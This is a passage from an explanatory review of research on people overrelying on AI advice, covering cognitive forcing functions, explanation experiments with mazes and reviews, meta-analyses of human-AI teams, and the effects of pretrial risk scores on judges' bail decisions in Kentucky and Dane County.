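A forcing function can present the advice without delay. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people a suggested solution with only part of the explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. In the first of two studies, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network whose connections had different lengths. In the second, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Both studies compared a partial explanation with a full one and with none.

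Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This counts somewhat against the idea that withholding information makes people think harder and so choose better. Any benefit from thinking about the missing information was smaller than the benefit of having it.

The result also appears to conflict with the meal experiment, where people with full explanations followed wrong advice most of the time. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Anyone can check the length of a path by adding up its parts, and a reader who knows a grammar rule can see whether it applies. In the meal task, the explanations gave carbohydrate and flavour figures for replacing the wrong ingredient. These explanations could be accurate without directly showing that the AI had overlooked something on the plate.

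People high in need for cognition again benefited more and performed better. A later workshop paper, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026), reports that the problem's difficulty also mattered. Participants engaged with the forcing function when they felt able to reason through the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. This is a serious weakness for professional use, because people most need protection from wrong advice when they can't easily work out the answer.

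### Checking a language model's plan

The text a language model produces in response to a request gives a reader much more to check than one suggested ingredient does. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested 214 people in Britain and the United States on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article and tidying the minutes of a meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft that the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately put an error in three of the five plans, and each error carried over into the draft. One plan had an incorrect step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

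Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were to use. They then went through one of four versions of the next stage:

- The assumptions group (45 people) chose at least one step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in proposing it.
- The what-if group (50) picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A third group (59) did both exercises.
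- The control group (60) just pressed a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated the work again and commented on it. The researchers counted someone as overreliant if they accepted a plan or draft that contained an error.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and only the difference between those two groups was significant. None of the three forcing functions did significantly better than pressing a button. According to the abstract, the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this comparison shows only that it did better than the what-if exercise.

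A second analysis conflicts with the simple percentages. The assumptions group had the highest percentage of accurate comments, but when Ghosh and colleagues fitted a model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, that group's odds of an accurate comment were 0.45 times those of the control group. Accurate comments were also more likely on the tasks with errors in the model, but less likely in the simple percentages. Both reversals would make sense if inaccurate comments had accidentally been counted as accurate in the model. The result would then be evidence that the exercise more than halved the odds of an inaccurate comment. The paper doesn't mention such an error, so it remains unclear whether the exercise helped, harmed or did nothing compared with the control.

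Interviews with 12 other people give some idea of what the exercises did. Participants who had skipped the plan had to look at it, and many went back to the source document. One said that thinking about assumptions "made my evaluation more structured", but another said the what-if questions interrupted their train of thought. In the main experiment, participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

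*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested whether reading the source first, highlighting it or writing one's own version would keep a language model's invented statements out of people's work. The researchers expected all three to help, but *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give to language models, cites the study as evidence that forcing functions may make automation bias worse.

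Flaws in advice can sometimes lead people to question it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, using responses from a fictional model called Theta and no forcing function. People relied less on wrong responses when the explanations contradicted themselves. But an agency can't count on such contradictions to alert people to errors, because a wrong explanation may be consistent.

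### The hundredth interruption

Most tests of forcing functions last a single session. In the meal experiment, people judged only 13 meals with each design. A caseworker might see the same prompt thousands of times, and de Jong warns that its effect may wear off as people learn to get past it without thinking. He bases this on research showing that people start to dismiss computer warnings automatically when they see them often. Nobody measured this effect over time in the experiments described here, but it is a plausible risk for any fixed prompt. An answer-first screen could also become less effective if staff learn to type any number to make the score appear.

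The delay does not shrink over time. A 30-second wait on each of 40 files adds 20 minutes to a working day, even if every score is correct. De Jong points out that employers often buy AI tools to speed up work, and that a rival product without the delay will look more attractive.

Buçinca and colleagues propose interrupting people only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, for example when the AI is uncertain. This would save time and might slow habituation, but it would miss errors the AI makes with confidence, and people might take the absence of an interruption as a sign that the advice is safe. According to Communications of the ACM, the same Harvard group also built a system that adapts to the user. It asks questions to gauge how much a person relies on the AI and intervenes more with those who rely on it heavily. De Jong objects that such a system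 has to assess the competence of the professionals it is supposed to assist, which takes away some of their control over how they work.

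## Explanations that are cheap to check: the maze experiments

Forcing functions make it harder to accept advice without thinking. An explanation can instead make the advice easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier explanations failed because of the effort needed to check them. They tested this idea with mazes, where they could vary that effort. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. The result may not carry over to risk scores, because no explanation of a score can show whether the person will be re-arrested.

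### More agreement, right or wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reported one of the experiments that had made explanations look ineffective. They recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. An AI gave its answer and its confidence as a percentage. Some participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for the answer to a logic question.

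The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In most earlier studies the AI was much more accurate than people, so anything that made people agree with it, including blind trust, would have raised their accuracy.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but they lowered accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

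The confidence figure was hard to improve on. In each set of 50 reviews the AI made eight mistakes, and seven of them were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence, so participants could find most of the errors by doubting the answers with low confidence. The result doesn't seem to be due to poor explanations, since highlights that a researcher chose by hand did not work significantly better on the reviews than the computed ones.

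### Weighing effort against reward

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by the effort involved. Judging a beer review takes seconds, so an explanation saves almost no effort. A logic question is hard, but following an explanation of the answer is also hard.

Their theory comes from behavioural economics. A person can accept the advice, which takes no effort, or check it, either by doing the task alone or by following the explanation. People check when they expect the benefit to exceed the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues state this in words, but the rule amounts to a simple comparison:

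check if (*a* − *r*) × *B* > *C*

Here *a* is the chance of a right answer after checking, *r* is the chance of a right answer after accepting the advice without checking, *B* is what a right answer is worth to the person, and *C* is the effort of the easiest way to check, in the same units as *B*.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, checking always leads to the right answer, and a right answer is worth 20 points. Checking then gains an average of (1 − 0.8) × 20 = 4 points. If solving an easy maze takes effort worth 1 point, people will check with or without an explanation, but if solving a hard maze takes effort worth 8 points, they will accept the advice.

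Now add an explanation that takes 1 point of effort to follow. People must still solve the hard maze in the 20% of cases where the explanation is wrong, so checking takes 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6 points on average and is worth doing. If the explanation takes 7 points to follow, checking takes 8.6 points and people go back to accepting the answer unchecked. A larger reward can also make checking worthwhile. If a right answer is worth 50 points, checking gains 10 points on average, which is more than the 8 points of effort the hard maze takes, so people will solve it even without an explanation.

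### Five studies and 731 people

Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits the path from the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the studies it was right 80% of the time. The basic explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. All participants were Americans on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They practised with feedback and then worked without it. In the first three studies they earned $4 for about 20 minutes, regardless of how many answers they got right.

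| Study | What varied | People compared | Newly recruited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maze difficulty, with a highlighted path or no explanation | 340 | 340 |
| 2 | A highlighted path or written directions | 340 | 170 |
| 3 | Five designs, from no explanation to a very obvious one | 286 | 31 |
| 4 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | 114 | 114 |
| 5 | The pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | 76 |
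| Total | | 1,156 | 731 |

The total of 731 counts each person once. Study 2 reused the 170 people from Study 1 who had seen highlighted paths, and Study 3 reused the 255 people who had worked on hard mazes in the first two studies.

The paper plots the overreliance rates and lists the differences between groups in tables, but doesn't give the scale of those differences. They are almost certainly in log-odds, because some of the intervals extend beyond 100, which is impossible for a difference between two percentages. If so, they convert to the odds ratios below, each of which is the odds of accepting a wrong exit in the first group divided by the odds in the second.

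| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mazes: no explanation against highlighted path | 1.2 | 0.19 to 8.8 |
| Medium mazes: no explanation against highlighted path | 2.5 | 0.74 to 8.0 |
| Hard mazes: no explanation against highlighted path | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Medium mazes: written directions against highlighted path | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Hard mazes: written directions against highlighted path | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
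| Hard mazes: 1 cent against 50 cents | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| Hard mazes with bonuses: no explanation against highlighted path | 11.8 | 5.6 to 28.8 |

An odds ratio of 5.7 is a large effect. If a typical participant accepted half of the wrong exits without an explanation, they would accept about 15% with one.

#### Study 1: harder mazes

Half of the participants saw highlighted paths and half saw only the suggested exit. Within each half, some people did 30 easy and medium mazes, with wrong advice on six, and the others did 15 hard mazes, with wrong advice on three.

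Without an explanation, people accepted far more wrong advice on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only on hard mazes. In an exploratory analysis, it also raised accuracy on those mazes. Lower overreliance does not guarantee higher accuracy, because a participant could reject a wrong exit and then choose another wrong one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that explanations make no difference on easy mazes. The interval is wide enough to include a large reduction or a large increase in overreliance. They don't test whether the explanation helped more on hard mazes than on easy ones. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a difference of 1.6 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 1.1, so it could be due to chance.

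The researchers expected the explanation's effect on hard mazes to depend on need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking), but found no evidence that it did. In an exploratory analysis of medium mazes, the explanation made less difference to people with a higher need for cognition.

#### Studies 2 and 3: easier and harder explanations

In Study 2 the new participants read the AI's path as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right". To check it, they had to follow the list step by step through the maze. They accepted more wrong exits than people with highlighted paths, and about as many as people with no explanation. The written directions did not reduce overreliance, but there was also no sign that they made people trust the AI more. The researchers recruited the two groups at different times and did not randomly assign people between them, so other differences could have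 contributed to the results.

Study 3 made the AI's mistakes more obvious on hard mazes. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall, and for another 15, it continued in blue on the other side. Nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance has no fixed minimum, though the result is based on about 45 decisions.

The blue path is also more like an alarm than an explanation. To draw it, the software must detect that the path has crossed a wall, and software that can detect this could simply reject the path. The results with the blue path show what people do when an error is unmistakable, but few real systems can mark their own errors this way.

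#### Study 4: a bonus for right answers

Everyone in Study 4 did hard mazes in two blocks, one paying 1 cent for each right answer and the other 50 cents. Half of the participants saw highlighted paths in both blocks. People accepted fewer wrong exits when right answers paid more.

This is the best evidence that overreliance is partly a choice. The same people, working at the same level of difficulty with the same kind of help, did better when they had more to gain. In the other studies, people may have accepted wrong exits on hard mazes because they couldn't solve them. Study 4 also replicated Study 1's main finding with new participants, and the effect was larger.

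#### Study 5: the price of an explanation

The last study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits, starting at 50, for doing it with an explanation as well. After each of five choices, the software adjusted the lower payment to find the amount that made the two options seem equally attractive.

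People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. On medium mazes, 19 credits were worth just under 2 cents. The explanations people valued most also tended to reduce overreliance most. In the meal-planning task, by contrast, people who liked a system more tended to catch fewer of its mistakes.

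The amounts may be unreliable, because the payment rule printed in the paper does not match the paper's description of it. According to the description, the payment for the explanation should keep falling for someone who always chooses it, but under the printed rule it falls from 50 to 25 and then rises to 37.5. This may be only a misprint.

### How far the theory explains earlier failures

Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two studies to test the theory, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because the effect seemed small. They suspect that even the longer passages were too easy, since people could skim for key words. They also changed the theory, at first expecting explanations to add effort to easy tasks and later expecting them to make no difference.

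Changing the task after a failure is reasonable, but it means the maze studies show only that some explanations can reduce overreliance, not how often explanations in real systems do.

The theory is also easy to fit to past results. The researchers set the difficulty in the maze studies, but when they apply the theory to other people's experiments, they estimate the effort after seeing the results. For example, they say that checking the explanation in the meal-planning experiment took about as much effort as doing the task. But comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph made its mistake fairly easy to spot, and most people with plain explanations still followed the wrong advice. The theory can still account for this, because hardly anyone's pay depended on being right. But a theory that can explain results by either effort or reward is hard to refute unless researchers measure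 both in advance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also misreport one of that experiment's results. They write that forcing functions reduced reliance on right advice as well as wrong advice, "yielding no significant differences when humans are not aided by an AI". Read literally, this means that people with forcing functions did no better than people without AI. But Buçinca and colleagues found that people with forcing functions got about twice as many meals fully right as people without AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues probably meant the comparison between people with forcing functions and people with plain explanations, who did not differ significantly. The mistake doesn't affect the maze results, but it could mislead an agency deciding whether a tool with a forcing function is better than no tool.

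### Predictions that nobody can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people verify the answer. The paper compares the maze to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a path means searching many dead ends, but a person can check a proposed path just by following it. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer.

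Even in a maze, a path that crosses no walls proves that its exit is right, but someone who sees the path cross a wall still has to work out which exit to choose.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether the explanation helped people using AI outperform both the AI alone and people alone. All five explanations they classed as verifiable did. None of the other 24 clearly did, including the explanations in three tests of re-offending predictions and in Green and Chen's bail and loan tasks. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were public. At least one of the five successes, a quiz experiment, is also doubtful, because Bansal and colleagues, a group that included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it in a table of studies and written that none of them achieved this result.

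Explanations of risk scores are among the hardest to check, because the scores predict a future event. An explanation can list the features that raised the score, such as age and prior arrests, but the list will look equally sensible whether or not the defendant is later re-arrested. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to predictions of re-offending.

Under their rule, a judge who can't verify a prediction has little reason to spend effort on its explanation, because the difference between *a* and *r* is close to zero. Even an explanation that takes a second to read isn't worth the effort. Simplifying the explanation lowers *C* but doesn't increase the benefit of reading it.

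Fok and Weld also object to evaluating reliance by the outcome, since two loan applicants may have identical records and the same score, yet only one may default. They propose that a person should rely on an AI when it can be expected to be more accurate than that person. They compare this to a photographer who normally trusts a camera's automatic exposure but overrides it in snow. By this standard, an explanation of a risk score would be useful if it helped a judge recognise the kinds of case in which the score is less accurate than the judge.

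### Wrong inputs and missing facts

An explanation can also expose what Fok and Weld call a fatal flaw. Their example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. The doctor can see that something has gone wrong without knowing whether the patient has cancer.

The nearest equivalent for a risk score is a wrong input, and this is where the maze results should carry over best. Suppose a defendant has a score of 45%, and the explanation gives three missed court dates as the main reason. The judge opens the file and finds that two of them belong to another man with the same name. A clerk corrects the record and the score falls to 30%. The judge still can't check the prediction, but the number of missed court dates is a fact about the past and takes a minute to check. Without the explanation, the judge might not have known that this number mattered.

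A missing fact is harder to deal with. Perhaps the third missed date was the defendant's own, but he was in hospital that day. The judge knows this and can see from the explanation that the score counted the absence, but the explanation doesn't show how far to lower the estimate. It also can't include a fact that nobody recorded, so the judge has to notice that the fact is missing from the list.

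A list of features might also warn people against the double-counting that Green and Chen observed, but accuracy barely changed when they added such a list to the score. Their experiment did not test whether explanations help people catch wrong inputs, because every input came from the same records as the profile and there were no wrong ones to find.

Checking a score's inputs could easily lead a judge to trust the score more than the check justifies. If every input is correct, the judge has learned that the computer used the right record, but little about whether the model is any good.

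### A second model that disagrees

If people can't verify a prediction, a designer can at least show them the case against it. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested this on hotel reviews. Real guests wrote half of the reviews, and crowd workers who had seen only the hotel's name and website wrote the rest. In earlier research, people could tell real reviews from fake ones at most 62% of the time. Highlighted words may hint that a review is fake but can't prove it, so this task is more like judging a risk score than the maze task is.

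The 178 participants on Prolific each judged 20 reviews with a model's prediction, which was wrong for eight of the reviews. One group saw only the prediction, and a second also saw the words that supported it. A third saw the same prediction and supporting words, followed by another model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it. A fourth saw the first model's prediction with the words for and against it.

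A single explanation did not reduce overreliance compared with the prediction alone. Adding the second model's disagreement reduced it compared with both a single explanation and the two-sided explanation from one model, so more text can't fully explain the effect. People apparently took evidence against a prediction more seriously when it came from a model that disagreed.

Accuracy did not change significantly, which Reingold and colleagues present as a success. But there were only two possible answers, so if overreliance fell and total accuracy stayed the same, people must also have rejected more right predictions. With eight wrong predictions and 12 right ones, the gain from accepting wrong predictions three percentage points less often would be cancelled by accepting right ones two points less often. In the meal-planning task, forcing functions also led people to reject more of both wrong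 and right predictions.

The test also used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, about 10% of those available. The first model was right 87% of the time in general but only 60% of the time on these reviews, so doubting it made more sense than usual.

For risk scores, dissent could mean showing a judge two estimates. If one model puts a defendant's risk at 25% and another, equally accurate model puts it at 45%, the judge learns that the number depends heavily on the model's design. This doesn't make either figure easier to verify, but it gives the judge a reason not to treat either as precise.

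### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the people or the AI alone. Combining the two improved performance when people were more accurate than the AI and reduced it when the AI was more accurate. The experiments on bail and re-arrest mostly fall in the second group, because the scores were more accurate than most participants. In such cases, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the score more often, which doesn't help when the score is wrong.

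In an update in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. The update covers only generative AI, which produces text or images, and excludes simple predictive models such as most risk scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

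The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This result and that of Bansal and colleagues can both be true because they come from different comparisons. Bansal's group compared people who received AI advice with an explanation to people who received the advice alone. The pooled result comes from comparing separate experiments, and those with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better systems. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and do not claim that explanations caused the gain. The automated extraction may also contain errors, as the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

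Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, which is a reason to be cautious about applying results from online experiments to professionals. However, this comparison too is between experiments that differed in other ways.

A language model can produce a reason for almost any answer, so having a reason matters less than being able to check it easily. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that answers where Albert Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that names the town. The reader can check the answer by reading that sentence, much as they can check a maze solution by tracing the path. Contradictions are also easy to spot, which may be why they reduced reliance on wrong answers in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' study. A consistent argument without a source is harder to check, because the reader has to work through the reasoning and may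 not know whether its facts are true. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few explanation methods that take much less work to check than the task itself, and suggested building some.

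## Judges and pretrial risk scores

Judges who see a risk score before setting bail use it selectively. In real courts, scores and the recommendations attached to them change a minority of decisions. It is hard to say whether those changes amount to overreliance, because nobody finds out what a defendant in jail would have done if released.

### How a score reaches a judge

An American judge usually sees a pretrial score at a short hearing soon after the arrest. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), judges and other court staff in four large counties described hearings that lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often about five minutes. One judge got the reports only as each case began.

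Dane County, Wisconsin, uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. The PSA uses nine factors covering age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or gender. It gives a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these scores with state law, local policy and the county's resources to recommend conditions of release.

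The recommendation therefore depends on both a prediction and a policy. Two counties could give a defendant the same scores but make different recommendations because one tolerates more risk.

In the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, the economist Alex Albright distinguishes four arrangements. Judges may get no algorithmic information, a prediction alone, or a prediction with a recommendation. In the fourth arrangement, a binding rule decides the case. Kentucky moved from predictions alone to predictions with recommendations, which let researchers study the effect of adding a recommendation.

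### Kentucky's rise in releases

According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a summary of Albright's research, Kentucky's judges saw risk scores before June 2011. That month they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson studied what happened after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, and by more among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By early 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

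The number of people in jail changed less. An opinion article in The Hill describes only a small fall in Kentucky's detention rate, and says the fall faded. Both accounts can be right, because some defendants can afford bail and would go home whether or not they had to pay it. The article adds that detention fell dramatically in New Jersey, partly because of risk assessment, but rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after the county adopted risk assessment.

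Comparing one state before and after a reform can't show which part of the reform mattered. Since judges already had the scores, new information alone probably doesn't explain the rise. The decline is also hard to reconcile with simple automation bias, which doesn't explain why judges would stop following a tool that hasn't changed. Esthappan, citing Stevenson, links the decline to weakening support for the tool among court administrators.

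The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says the tool increased racial disparities in release, and *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a commentary in the Kentucky Law Journal, also attributes disparities to risk assessment. But a statewide gap can widen even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose a rural county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, a city has 50 of each, and judges in both places release half of each group without bail. If the rural judges then follow the recommendations and release 70% of each group, while the city's judges change nothing, the statewide rate rises from 50% for both groups to 63% for white defendants and 53% for Black defendants.

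Bail practice in Kentucky varies by place. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that nearly 60% of cases are subject to money bail, and argues that where people live determines whether they stay in jail. To show that judges responded to the risk-scoring tool differently by race, researchers would have to compare Black and white defendants who had the same score and the same judge.

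### Separating the recommendation from the score

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses the cut-off to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the score. Defendants just below and just above the cut-off have nearly the same risk. Judges saw both groups' scores before and after June 2011, but only the group below the cut-off gained a recommendation.

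As an example with invented figures, suppose that lenient decisions rise from 40% to 58% just below the cut-off and from 38% to 42% just above it. The four-point rise above the cut-off reflects whatever else changed in Kentucky at the time. Subtracting it from the 18-point rise below the cut-off leaves 14 points as the effect of the recommendation, a 35% increase on the starting rate of 40%.

Albright estimates that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the risk-score cut-off. In an earlier draft, Albright (2024) put the increase at 50%, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the analysis, but its direction has stayed the same. The estimate may not hold for defendants with very low scores, whom judges might have released anyway.

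Her explanation is that a recommendation reduces the personal penalty a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the official tool recommended release. McLaughlin and Spiess describe the reverse case, in which a judge fears blame for releasing someone against advice. If a lenient recommendation halves the personal penalty for a wrongful release, the cut-off for detention in their model rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%. The judge will then release a defendant whose risk is 60%, although the estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

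The tool has changed the policy that such a judge applies, even though the judge is not overrelying on the prediction. Green and Chen's bail score appeared to have the same effect on online workers.

Albright says only that her results are consistent with this explanation. Judges may also follow a recommendation because it saves effort or because they take it as a sign of what the legislature wants. Her comparison can't separate these motives. A rise in lenient decisions also doesn't show that the decisions were right.

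Elections provide separate evidence that judges' personal stakes matter, because an approaching vote makes a controversial release riskier for the judge without making the algorithm more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed, so the extra deference brought little visible benefit.

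### A randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County tested the PSA on real defendants from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court commissioner and the lawyers received the scores and recommendation at only a randomly chosen half of eligible hearings. The commissioner, a judicial officer, chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant leave without depositing money if they promise to return.

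The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and one missed court date. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call" and said he would go along with the PSA, which recommended a signature bond. PBS Wisconsin reports that the man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record but broke his promise to the court that October. Neither event shows whether the recommendation was right.

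The latest published analysis of the trial is *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025). They analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from interim data that cover about 40% of the trial's cases. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the PSA's recommendation, based on counts in their 2024 preprint.

| PSA's recommendation | Matched when the judge did not see it | Matched when the judge saw it |
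|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85.1% (510 of 599) | 88.6% (543 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 69.9% (659 of 943) | 75.5% (716 of 948) |

Showing the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. The paper reports that the judge went against the PSA in slightly more than 30% of cases, but those decisions weren't overrides, because the judge hadn't seen the recommendation in those hearings. When the judge did see it, they disagreed with it in 24.5% of cases.

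Most agreement between a judge and a tool is not evidence that the tool influenced the judge. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with a risk tool's recommendations. But in Dane County, the judge agreed with the PSA 70% of the time without seeing it.

The judge also set cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it did not. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail was 25.2% without the PSA and 25.6% with it. Comparing only those two rates would not have shown the tool's influence.

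### Judging decisions without seeing every outcome

Agreement with the PSA doesn't show whether it improved decisions, so Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: setting cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who then committed a new crime. Court records reveal only the second kind, because nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

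Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 100 defendants, and an unknown number of them, *N*, would commit no new crime on a signature bond. In the half without the PSA, 55 of these *N* people get signature bonds, so the other *N* − 55 face unnecessary cash bail. In the half with the PSA, 60 get signature bonds, so *N* − 60 face unnecessary bail. If *N* is the same in both halves, the PSA has prevented five unnecessary bail decisions, whatever *N* is. Random assignment makes *N* approximately the same, so researchers can estimate how the PSA changed the number of errors without knowing how many errors the judge made.

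Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in total errors or in either type of error. The 2024 preprint reports the same for missed court dates and violent crime. They also found no sign that the judge had become better at choosing when to override the PSA, either in cases where it recommended cash bail or in cases where it did not.

They also asked what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. The PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge set it for about 25%, and following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary bail. They conclude in the abstract that replacing the judge with the PSA would make classification worse. For new crimes, this is clear only if unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime. If the two errors count equally, the data don't show whether the judge or the PSA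 does better. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any relative weight between 0.01 and 100.

For violent crime, the judge did better than the PSA's recommendation even when both kinds of error were weighted equally. But only 5% of defendants were involved in a new violent crime, so by this standard nearly all cash bail looks unnecessary, and setting less of it gives a better result. The PSA's recommendation was also based on missed court dates and other crimes, so this is an unfair test of the recommendation as a whole.

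The trial could hide a benefit of the PSA because the same judge decided cases with and without it. The judge might have learned from the PSA, as Green and Chen's participants apparently did, and applied the lesson to cases without it, which would shrink the measured difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that earlier cases did not influence later ones, and they used only first arrests to make this more plausible. That keeps any defendant from appearing in both halves of the trial, but the judge could still have learned from earlier cases.

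### No fall in crime or missed court dates

The trial's final report appeared before the 2025 paper but covers the results more fully. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarize it in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* and report modest but significant changes in commissioners' decisions. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 58% received signature bonds without the PSA and 45% with it. Most of the difference was due to more defendants receiving cash bail of $500 or less, 19% without the PSA and 30% with it.

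These changes had no significant effect on crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The share of defendants involved in new crime was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it. Danser and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, the PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, because people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Second, bail itself may not have deterred misconduct. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision.

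If that estimate is right, crime rates were a very weak test of the PSA. If the PSA changed about 6% of bail decisions and 5% of the affected defendants behaved differently as a result, it would alter the behaviour of about three defendants in every 1,000 (0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003). The trial could hardly have detected an effect that small, even if every changed decision were an improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis avoids this weakness because it compares decisions with what defendants would have done on a signature bond.

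An overall average can also hide opposite effects on different groups. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, an earlier analysis of the interim data, found suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women at every risk level but stricter for men it rated as risky. It found no substantial effect on racial differences. The 2025 paper found no significant change in errors for either men or women. That doesn't rule out a shift in leniency, because a judge can become more lenient without becoming more or less accurate.

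The county extended the tool four years before the final report. The memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. Commissioners may still depart from the PSA, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

### The same score for a poor and an affluent defendant

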